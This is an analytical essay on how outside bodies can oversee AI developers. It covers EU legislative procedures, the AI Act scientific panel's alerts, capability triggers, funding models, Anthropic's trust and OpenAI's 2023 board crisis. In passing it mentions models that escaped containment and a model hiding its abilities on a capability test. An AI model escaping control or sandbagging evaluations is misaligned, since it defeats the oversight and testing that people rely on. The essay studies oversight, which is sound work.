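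The power to delay matters most when the other side is in a hurry, and AI developers usually are. A law that makes developers wait for an oversight body's advice before each launch should therefore set a deadline for that advice. Otherwise, a body that could never win a vote for a ban could block launches indefinitely by not replying.

### What happened to the Parliament's amendments

Later treaties gave the Parliament stronger rights, but not always in the way the names of the procedures suggest.

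| Procedure | What the Parliament could do | What happened if it disagreed with the Council |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give an opinion | The Council decided once it had the opinion |
| Cooperation, from 1987 | Propose amendments and reject the Council's text | The Council could overrule a rejection, or change an amendment that the Commission supported, only unanimously |
| Co-decision, from 1993 | Amend and reject | After failed talks, the Council could restore its own text, which became law unless the Parliament rejected it |
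| Co-decision, from 1999 | Amend and reject | After failed talks, there was no law |

*The Power of the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter* (Tsebelis, 1994) explains why the second row matters. In the Council at that time, 54 of the 76 votes were enough to accept an amendment that the Commission supported, but all twelve governments had to agree to change it. The Parliament could look for wording that just enough governments preferred to the existing law, and a government that wanted something slightly different would struggle to get it. This is a proposal right with partial protection against amendment. An AI company's charter could copy it by letting a simple majority of directors accept an oversight body's condition but requiring all of them to agree before rewriting it.

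The 1993 procedure gave the Parliament a veto but let the Council make the last offer. By the logic of the testing example, this change might have reduced the Parliament's influence, as Tsebelis and others argued at the time. The Parliament countered this in 1994, when talks failed over a directive on telephone services and the Council restored its own text. The Parliament voted the text down to show that it would reject any text restored in this way. The vote left members who wanted the directive without it, but it made the Parliament's future threats believable, an effect that a one-round model can't capture.

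Several studies track what happened to the Parliament's amendments. In *The European Parliament and Environmental Legislation*, Tsebelis and Kalandrakis (1999) examined laws on chemical pollutants under the cooperation procedure. The official acceptance rate for their sample was 43%, but they put the true rate at 49% because some amendments repeated the same change in different places, and others failed on legal grounds but reappeared in later laws. They judged 15% of the amendments important or very important, and found these as likely to be accepted as the rest.

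The Council accepted the Parliament's important changes as often as its minor ones, which is encouraging for supporters of proposal rights. Meta, by contrast, has been more willing to rewrite its rules than to rebuild its enforcement. It may have helped that the Parliament sent exact legal wording, which the Council often had to deal with before a law could pass.

Across all subjects under the cooperation procedure, the Council accepted roughly two-fifths of the Parliament's amendments at the first reading and a fifth at the second. The rate fell even though the Parliament's formal rights were stronger at the second reading, because the easiest amendments had already passed and only the contested ones were left. Comparing acceptance rates across stages therefore doesn't measure the strength of the Parliament's rights at each.

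*Legislative Procedures in the European Union* (Tsebelis, Jensen, Kalandrakis and Kreppel, 2001) compared about 5,000 amendments under cooperation and the first version of co-decision. The European Parliament did somewhat better overall under co-decision. The Commission's opinion mattered more under cooperation, as one would expect if the Parliament's influence there depended on the Commission's support. The comparison is imperfect because the two procedures covered different subjects and years, and members may draft more ambitious amendments when they have stronger rights.

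The European Parliament has no general right to propose laws. A majority of its members can ask the Commission for a proposal, and the Commission has to give reasons if it declines. If the AI Act proved too weak, the Parliament could amend or reject a Commission proposal to strengthen it, but it couldn't propose a stronger law itself. The existing law would stay in force at least until the Commission proposed a change.

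### Who can start a review in Brussels

Under the AI Act, the Commission can open an inquiry into a general-purpose model on its own initiative, and a few others can ask it to. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the channels open since August. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about the model's developer. Staff and contractors can report a developer anonymously. Anyone can use the general complaints tool, but it doesn't cover developers' duties for general-purpose models, so members of the public can't use it to raise concerns about the model itself.

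The AI Act's scientific panel, which is separate from the UN's, has the most developed right to raise an alarm. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026. Article 90 lets them send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model, request measures or place the model under the Act's strictest duties.

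The procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

1. Any member can decide to prepare an alert without an invitation.
2. At least half of the panel plus one, which is 31 of the 60, must vote to send it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information, and the two weeks then start only once it has the answer.
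4. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

This is an agenda right, because the panel can make officials consider a question they would rather avoid. But the Office has all the discretion, since Article 90 (ai-act-law.eu) says the Commission "may exercise" its powers after an alert. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a developer's documents, but not when it closes an alert, and it sets no penalty for missing the two-week deadline. If nobody acts, the model stays on the market. In the testing example, this would be the right to ask for a discussion when the default is 0.

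The panel also needs help to gather evidence. Only a member whom the Commission's side has appointed as rapporteur, or lead author, can request a developer's documents. A third of the panel must support the request, and the AI Office must find it necessary. The Commission pays members for work the AI Office has asked for, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts members start themselves. An expert with a university job may well find time for one unpaid alert, but probably not for several a year.

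The panel had issued no publicly known alert by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which describes a meeting on 23 November, mentions none, but it reports that the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. This may have been more useful than an alert, because the Commission was already investigating and the companies had a legal duty to answer the questions truthfully. The account doesn't say which questions came from the panel, so outsiders can't tell how much difference it made.

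The panel was also less than six months old, so the absence of alerts is hard to interpret. The AI Office may have acted quickly enough to make alerts unnecessary, or members may have lacked the evidence to persuade 30 colleagues. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders that urges the Commission to follow its requests with every further step the Act allows, up to fines and removal from the market. Its writers evidently don't think the requests alone are enough.

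A small change would make alerts much stronger. An evaluation of the model could start automatically unless the AI Office closed the alert within two weeks and published its reasons. The Office would keep the final decision, but it would have to act to prevent an evaluation rather than to start one.

The EU also has a body with seats for different interests, the Advisory Forum. According to Uuk, at its second meeting in November the forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views, and discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for its advice. Only the scientific panel may issue qualified alerts, so the EU has given experts a stronger agenda right than it has given stakeholders.

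### Reviews that start by themselves

With an automatic trigger, which is L4 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues, nobody has to open a case. So a developer can't lobby officials to leave a particular model alone, and an oversight body doesn't have to accuse a company of anything before a case begins.

The AI Act already contains one trigger. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so carries systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer then has to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity standards. Crossing the threshold does not delay a launch or convene an outside body.

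Training compute is easy to estimate but a poor measure of danger. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens would need about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just above, though hardly any more dangerous. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that the threshold was already quickly becoming outdated as smaller models became more capable. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but they expect developers to contest such decisions, and wealthy ones could use the process to delay the stricter rules. Even an automatic trigger needs someone to keep it up to date, and the Commission has the power to revise this one.

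A capability threshold would trigger a review when a model passed a test of, for example, its ability to break into computer systems. This is closer to what people worry about, but tests can be wrong. Suppose developers release 20 models a year and two of them are dangerous. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would trigger about 3.4 reviews a year and miss a dangerous model every two and a half years on average. If either of two such tests could trigger a review, and their errors were independent, there would be about 5.3 reviews a year and one miss every twelve and a half years. For a body with enough staff, that reduction in misses seems worth the extra reviews. It would probably be smaller in practice, because a model that hides its abilities in one test may also hide them in the other.

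Developers may also respond by testing late or not at all. A sensible rule would treat a model without a valid test result as if it had crossed the threshold. The open letter that Uuk describes raises a similar problem with existing law, whose most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter calls on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

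Legislators would also have to decide what happens once a trigger is met. The testing example suggests that a body that can only vote would do better with a set testing requirement than with a ban on the launch until it consents. If the law required exactly 12 weeks of outside testing unless both sides agreed to something else, the result would be 12 weeks whoever made the proposal. A legislature or a citizens' assembly could in effect make the proposal in advance by choosing that number before anyone had a particular model to defend.

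### An experiment with three defaults

So far, the evidence for the model's main point is stronger for legislatures and school budgets than for AI companies. Nobody has yet compared developers that write their own test plans with developers that have to respond to a plan written by an outsider.

Researchers could test the model by having the developer draft the plan for half of its releases and the oversight body for the other half, in random order. The other side could only accept or refuse the draft. In the example, the model predicts that the body's draft will produce 2 more weeks of testing than the developer's when the default is 0 weeks, no more when it is 10, and 10 more when it is 26. If who drafts the plan made no difference even with a default of 26 weeks, supporters of proposal rights would have to explain why.

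A larger predicted difference would also make the experiment shorter. If testing times typically varied by about 4 weeks for other reasons, researchers would need around 63 releases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-week difference, but only four or five for a 10-week difference. Researchers should therefore test the harsh default first, though developers are least likely to accept that one. A regulator might persuade them to try it on minor updates, with the default scaled down to days.

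A public log would be more useful than an experiment for judging the EU panel's agenda right. It could list each alert that members began to draft, whether it reached 31 votes, what the AI Office did and why. It should also note whether the Office was already looking into the matter. If alerts mostly opened inquiries that officials had not planned, the agenda right would have proved useful. If they mostly concerned models already under investigation, the panel might do better to ask for a larger role in writing the questions.

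## Who controls the money and the seats

The EU's scientific panel may seldom use its right to send alerts, because its members would do the work unpaid. The fourth dispute is over whether control of funds and appointments matters more than any right over individual decisions. People who think it does argue that a funder doesn't have to win an argument about every release, because everyone already knows the consequences of disagreeing. Sceptics reply that this influence is slow and indirect, while a launch can happen in a day.

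### How Congress closed its technology office

The US Office of Technology Assessment is the usual example of how an oversight body can lose its funding. Congress created it in 1972 to explain technical matters to legislators. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed it. Its staff produced about 750 studies. They avoided telling Congress what to do and usually set out several options and their likely effects. Republicans won both houses in 1994 and promised to cut Congress's own spending. Congress then stopped funding the office, whose last annual budget was about $22 million, and it closed in September 1995.

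Opponents of the Office of Technology Assessment closed it without repealing the law that created it. They only had to block one item in a spending bill, because the office's yearly funding ended unless Congress voted to renew it. They argued that its studies arrived too late and overlapped with other agencies' work. Some House members tried to revive it in 2019 with $6 million, but the final budget didn't include the money.

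The office's history doesn't quite support the idea that funders punish unwelcome findings. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who thought a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too unlikely to be a basis for policy. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper. The office refused and operated for another eleven years, since the Pentagon didn't fund it. A grant from a third party can protect a body fairly well from the people it examines, but much less from the effects of an election.

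### Grants, levies and trusts

The main alternative is to charge the industry. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms pay it according to their revenue, staff and trading, so it doesn't need Congress to approve its funding each year. Federal law requires almost every firm that deals with the public to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm usually has to close.

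FINRA shares these powers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency that approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA's bylaws require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from inside. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can exercise by itself.

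| Source of money | Who can cut it off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly grant | The legislature, by not renewing it | A new majority can close the body |
| Levy on the industry | Lawmakers, or the agency that approves the levy | Income may depend on the industry's growth |
| Irrevocable trust | Nobody, until the money runs out | The sponsor decides whether to add more |

A levy on developers' revenue would give an AI oversight body a financial reason not to stop a product. If the body received 0.1% of that revenue, stopping a product that earned $10 billion a year would cost it $10 million a year. Legislators could avoid most of this conflict by fixing the body's budget first and then dividing the bill among developers.

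The Oversight Board has an irrevocable trust, but it still depends on Meta to top up the fund. An endowment large enough to cover the board's costs from investment returns would remove that dependence. At a 4% return after inflation, a body that spends $30 million a year would need $750 million. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in November from its share listing and a concurrent private share sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The endowment would have taken 0.7% of that, so developers can afford to fund independent oversight up front instead of in instalments.

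### A standards authority with three founders

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modeling a new body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), on FINRA. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that SAFA would turn the companies' public safety promises into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that it would also write rules for reporting incidents and set the qualifications for auditors. The founders would therefore have a say in who is qualified to audit them.

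The companies first wanted federal oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). In July Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body backed by the US government. The White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the work stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly objected. 李 reports that officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

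Without the government, the plan lacks two features that make FINRA strong. No law would require developers to join, and no agency would supervise the authority or enforce its decisions. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. A founder that disliked a finding could leave and withdraw its funding.

The September reports don't name a source of funds. The three founders are the obvious candidates, and if they contributed equally, each would pay a third. Rosenbacke and colleagues would cap each contributor to an independent body at 20% of its funding, which would require at least five contributors. Some people in the industry also fear that the authority could become a barrier to smaller competitors, which is similar to Gomez's complaint about a cartel.

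The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan to be chief executive. He was a partner at the venture capital firm a16z and then advised the White House on AI until June 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). They have also contacted Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. Other names under discussion included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as scientific advisers, Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The working group had not contacted everyone on its list. The developers would be choosing their own overseers, though several of the candidates know the subject well. At the end of September the authority had not announced a chief executive, budget or membership rules.

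Public bodies can have legal powers without the resources to use them. In October 2024, Ireland designated nine authorities to receive powers under the EU's AI Act, among them the Ombudsman for Children and the Environmental Protection Agency. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked them about resources before the powers were due to start in August 2026. None of the seven that replied had received extra money, according to Irish Legal News' *No additional funding provided to bodies gaining AI regulation powers*. The government had told some of them not to expect any. The council believes the Data Protection Commission is the only one of the nine with the necessary technical knowledge.

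These authorities mostly protect people from the way organisations use AI, so we can learn little from the survey about the supervision of frontier developers. It does show that a government can appear to regulate while spending little. An ombudsman who gains the right to demand technical documents but has no engineer to read them is in the same position as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal.

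### Research grants with conditions

A funder can also put pressure on the people being overseen. American biologists came under this kind of pressure in 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA experiments on the advice of a special committee. The guidelines banned some experiments and required others to take place under one of four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to sealed rooms with airlocks.

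No statute made these rules binding, but the NIH paid for much of the country's academic biology and could withdraw grants from an institution that broke them. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA in two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. He lost several grants and resigned as chair of his department.

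The threat of losing NIH money was an effective sanction because laboratories had few other funders of that size. Universities also had a reason to police their own staff, since one careless researcher could endanger everyone's grants. Each institution had to run a local safety committee, so the NIH didn't need an inspector in every laboratory.

Private companies didn't need the grants, and the guidelines were voluntary for them. Many followed the rules anyway, probably because they feared legislation and wanted to hire university scientists. The ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was binding on companies too, because it applied to everyone who did such experiments in the city, whoever paid for them.

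### Federal contracts and model constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, June 2026) proposes using government purchases in a similar way. A council of 100 Americans, chosen by lot to represent the country, would serve for two years. After a three-month briefing, they would select three constitutions for AI models, documents that set out the values a model should follow. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

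The council would choose among constitutions written by others. Developers, research groups and universities could submit drafts, as could any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests models, would check the submissions for gaps and risks and could reconvene the council if new AI abilities made a constitution inadequate. Later councils could keep, amend or replace the constitutions chosen earlier.

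Whoever supplies the drafts has much of the power, as in Romer and Rosenthal's study of school budgets. If each of the three largest developers submitted the constitution it already used and the council approved all three, nothing would change. The public's right to submit drafts reduces this risk, but an outside group would need to know a lot about training to write a draft that works. A right to amend drafts before the first selection would help more.

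Developers could refuse the terms and give up federal business. Frazier expects few to do so, partly because private customers might also prefer a model that meets the government's standard. Suppose accepting a constitution would cost a developer $500 million a year in lost sales. The developer would refuse if its federal contracts brought in only $200 million in profit, but would accept if private customers who valued the standard added another $400 million. The proposal depends heavily on those private customers, and nobody has yet measured how many there are.

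Anthropic has shown that a developer can refuse a government customer's demands. In 2025 it signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed the company to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The contract was worth less than 1% of the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which The Tech Portal puts at $33.24 billion.

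In that dispute, the government used its purchasing power to loosen a developer's restrictions. Anyone who wants to use public contracts to make AI safer has to consider who will write the conditions in five years. Frazier's council would have the advantage of taking the choice of constitutions away from officials, but officials would still decide how much to buy.

### Developers that rely on private capital

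A funder has little leverage over a company that doesn't need its money this year. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. It has promised to spend about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its cash would cover payments at that rate for almost two years even if it sold nothing. After that, it would need money from customers and investors.

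Anthropic's suppliers have the most financial leverage over it. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The chipmaker Broadcom's notes finance chips at 9% interest, which accumulates until Anthropic repays it. Rijo's summary mentions no safety terms in either arrangement, and a revenue target gives managers another reason to launch on time. An oversight body that tried to slow a release would be working against contracts already signed.

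Public grants and contracts are weak tools against the largest developers, although they could work on universities, small companies and the hospitals that buy AI systems. Control of specialised chips would provide leverage more like that of the NIH's grants, and a government can restrict chip sales by law without being a major customer.

### The accounts that brought down a Commission

In December 1998 the European Parliament refused to approve the European Commission's accounts for 1996, after an official named Paul van Buitenen had given members documents about fraud and favouritism. All 20 commissioners resigned within three months, so the vote seems at first to have removed them.

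The refusal took no money from the Commission, which had spent the 1996 budget long before. But the Parliament also had the right to dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. A dismissal motion failed in January 1999, with 232 votes in favour and 293 against. The two institutions then agreed to let five independent experts investigate. The experts reported on 15 March that they had found it hard to identify anyone at the Commission who accepted responsibility. The largest group in the Parliament announced that it would now vote for dismissal, and the commissioners resigned that night.

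In an earlier vote, in November 1984, the Parliament refused to approve the accounts for 1982. The refusal had no effect on that Commission, which was about to leave office anyway and finished its term on schedule. The same financial power had a great effect when commissioners could lose their jobs, which helps to separate the effect of refusing the accounts from that of the threat of dismissal.

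The 1999 resignation is better evidence for control of seats, combined with a good investigation, than for control of money. It also shows the drawback of a power that can only remove the whole commission. Members who believed the allegations against one or two commissioners hesitated to dismiss the other 18, and the first motion failed.

### Four of Anthropic's seven directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the AI industry's main experiment with control of board seats. It holds a single share of a special class, Class T, that lets it appoint four of the company's seven directors. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar right to appoint OpenAI's directors.

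A majority of directors can dismiss a chief executive, reject a spending plan or postpone a launch, so on paper the trust's power is broader than a veto over releases. Directors can also stop a plan before anyone would need to veto it. But trustees don't instruct the directors they appoint, who have their own duty to balance shareholders' interests against the company's public purpose.

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust has a right to advance notice of actions such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This may explain Bilanz's report that the trust can block important decisions. Trustees who hear of a plan in time can ask their four directors to stop it, or replace directors who refuse.

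The trust's right to choose most of the directors gives it a majority only if it fills the seats. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. For more than four months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, although nobody had taken away the trust's right to a majority. Under the company's certificate at the time, the chief executive could break a tie as long as he was a director without a conflict of interest.

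Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Small investors could receive up to 20% of the shares on offer (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), but the shares gave them very little control over the company.

| Holder | What it votes on | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| The trust, through one Class T share | Four of the seven directors | None |
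| The seven co-founders, through one Class F share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors | None in this share, but large personal holdings |
| Holders of Class A shares, including the public | The other 49.9% on general matters | Full |
| Employees, through Class E shares | Certain limited matters | None in these shares |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder still at the company gets one vote on how to use the Class F share. If a simple majority decides, four founders control every general shareholder vote. Dario Amodei's holding of ordinary shares, including some stock options, was worth about $20 billion at the listing price of $83. The trustees have no such stake, which is the best argument for letting them choose most of the board.

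### Who can overrule the trustees

The trust's value depends on how hard it is to remove. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it didn't publish the required percentages. loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation, which allows conversion of the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's agreement. The override is presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. The trust is also a party to a voting agreement, which was private too.

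In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the listing documents to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees receive their special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, which might favour people who care about the company's mission, though they are still the founders' colleagues.

If this reading is right, the structure protects the trust well from outside investors but rather poorly from insiders. That may suit founders who fear that shareholders will push for growth above all else. It is less suitable for an oversight body, whose main job is to restrain the people who run the company. thezvi also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

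Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and the Class F share has disappeared, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An outsider would then need more than one annual election to replace the whole board. For now, Anthropic is using its exemption from some Nasdaq rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its board nominations committee. It has also created a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

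The trustees' one-year terms make careless members easier to replace. Because the trustees choose their own successors, short terms also let a cautious majority drop a difficult colleague within months. A nonrenewable six-year term would give trustees less reason to please anyone, but a poorly chosen trustee would stay longer.

The trust has not publicly removed a director over a safety decision. As with the Swiss regulator's unused power over Credit Suisse, outsiders can't tell whether this reflects good conduct or timidity. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities because of its public purpose. One documented case of the trust's directors outvoting the other three on a launch would be much more informative than this warning.

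### Worker directors in Germany and Finland

Most proposals for public or stakeholder directors would give them fewer seats than Anthropic's trust has. Economists have good evidence on minority seats because some countries require companies to let workers elect directors. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, relies on a natural experiment in Germany, where workers had a right to a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of stock corporations. In August 1994 a reform dropped this requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for most existing ones.

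Jäger and his co-authors compared companies founded shortly before the reform with companies founded shortly after it, which were probably alike in most other ways. They also checked the results against limited liability companies, whose rules the reform didn't change. Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages or on labour's share of income. Companies with worker directors invested, if anything, more, contrary to fears that such directors would scare off investment.

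*Voice at Work*, by Schoefer, Jäger and Jarkko Harju, studies a 1991 Finnish law that let workers in companies with at least 150 employees ask for representation on the board or another management body, usually with a small minority of the seats. It compares companies above and below that size, before and after the law. Representation slightly raised productivity and the chance that a company survived. It made no difference to how many workers quit and had at most small benefits for job quality. In interviews and surveys, participants described the arrangement mainly as a way to share information.

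So minority seats worked more like a right to information than a power over decisions, probably because the majority voted together. On a nine-member board, three outside directors who want to delay an AI launch need two of the other six votes. If each of those six independently has a 20% chance of supporting a delay, it passes about 34% of the time, compared with 2% on a board of nine such directors and no outsiders. But if the six always follow the chief executive, and he wants a delay 20% of the time, it passes 20% of the time with or without the outsiders.

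Workers and shareholders are about as divided over wages as over any subject, so shareholders' directors had strong reason to stay united. Directors may be less united about a dangerous model, since an accident could ruin the company as well as hurt the public. German workers also had unions and elected works councils before they got board seats, so the seats may have added little. The public has no comparable way to influence an AI company. For both reasons, the studies may understate what outside directors could do at one.

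Even half the seats may not give control. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers usually elect half of the supervisory board, but the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has a second vote if there is a tie. Anthropic's board was in a similar position while the trust's fourth seat was vacant.

Danish industrial foundations are a closer comparison for a trust with a full majority. They control large companies such as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, and Steen Thomsen and his colleagues found that these companies replace managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than others. This suggests that a majority owner can make a company patient. Patience is useful for safety, but replacing managers less often is a drawback for a trust that may have to dismiss one. The foundations also own shares that pay dividends, while Anthropic's trust has no financial interest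 in the company.

### Testing seats and money against vetoes

Evidence from AI companies alone can't settle this dispute, because there are too few companies and their structures keep changing. Hospitals could provide better data, because many are setting up committees to review the AI systems they buy, and a health authority could vary those committees' rights at random. For example, it could recruit 200 hospitals and divide them into four groups of 50.

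| | Committee can only advise | Committee can veto a purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital renews its budget each year | 50 hospitals | 50 hospitals |
| Outside fund guarantees its budget for five years | 50 hospitals | 50 hospitals |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of secure funding, and comparing the columns the effect of a veto. With 100 hospitals on each side of a comparison, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 25% in the share of hospitals that changed or cancelled a purchase because of the committee. They would need roughly four times as many hospitals to learn whether a veto works better with secure funding, assuming that extra benefit were as large as the veto's own effect. A second trial could compare the veto with the right to appoint the manager who buys the systems.

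A hospital that cancels a software purchase gives up much less than a developer that cancels a launch, so the results would mostly concern ordinary decisions. To study larger decisions, researchers need records from inside developers. Anthropic's board could publish, after a delay of a year or two, how often directors appointed by the trust voted differently from the other directors on a release, and which side won. A long run of unanimous votes would be hard to interpret because managers may withdraw plans they expect to fail, so the minutes would also have to include withdrawn plans.

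Some of the most useful facts are already in the trust agreement and the voting agreement, which specify who can overrule the trustees and whether anything limits their choice of directors. The company could immediately publish any of these terms that it still keeps private, without compromising its technology.

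## Whether a power to stop holds when it is used

A trust agreement can specify who may overrule the trustees, but it can't ensure that the company obeys them. The last of the five disputes is over whether a strong formal power survives a conflict with the people who run the company. Advocates of hard powers expect a clear legal right to hold, while sceptics expect staff, investors and suppliers to find a way around it once enough money is at stake. OpenAI's board used such a power in 2023 and lost the public conflict that followed, though it made mistakes that a better-prepared body could avoid.

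### Five days in November

At the time, a nonprofit board controlled all of OpenAI, including the subsidiary that sold its products. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no right to dismiss the directors. The board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman; president Greg Brockman; chief scientist Ilya Sutskever; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

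Much of the evidence about what OpenAI's directors did is sworn testimony from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder, brought against OpenAI over its turn towards profit. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it didn't have to decide whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

On Thursday 16 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reconstructs much of what followed from trial exhibits. The board announced its decision on Friday and gave one reason, that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. The directors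 also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that evening.

Executives soon told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and that its collapse would defeat its mission. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever recalls Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever opposed it and remembers the other directors being much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

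By Sunday the directors were negotiating with Altman about his return, but they then stood by their decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman and every OpenAI employee.

On Monday, employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. More than 750 people signed it, nearly the whole staff. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed four days after signing Altman's dismissal. Some investors were exploring a lawsuit against the directors. Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

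### What the directors had and what they lacked

The directors had a clear legal right to remove Altman and enough votes to do it. Taylor and Summers later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. No court or shareholder overruled the directors, who gave up their power while they still legally held it.

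The board was short of information long before it dismissed Altman. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that Toner testified she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised that nobody had told her. The case against Altman rested largely on a 52-page memo by Sutskever, who took most or all of its screenshots from Murati. He did not check her accounts with the other people named in them, and he knew of no director who had. He testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

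The thin evidence made it harder to explain the decision in public. The directors could not easily describe their best evidence without exposing Murati, and Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much she had contributed. Staff therefore had to weigh one vague sentence from the board against what they knew of their chief executive. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

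The directors also had no allies outside the board. They had not prepared Microsoft for the dismissal, and it put at risk a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, in which employees were about to sell shares. Murati, their choice of successor, was working for Altman's return within two days. Shear, who replaced her for about two days, promised an investigation into why the board had dismissed Altman.

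Directors might give up a power they still hold if they expect using it to leave them worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's directors valued the company at 10 with its staff but without Altman, at 4 with Altman, and at 0 if the staff left to do the same work at Microsoft. If *p* is the chance that the staff would leave, standing firm has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*), which is more than 4 only if *p* is below 60%. A letter from nearly all the staff threatening to leave would raise most estimates of *p* well above 60%.

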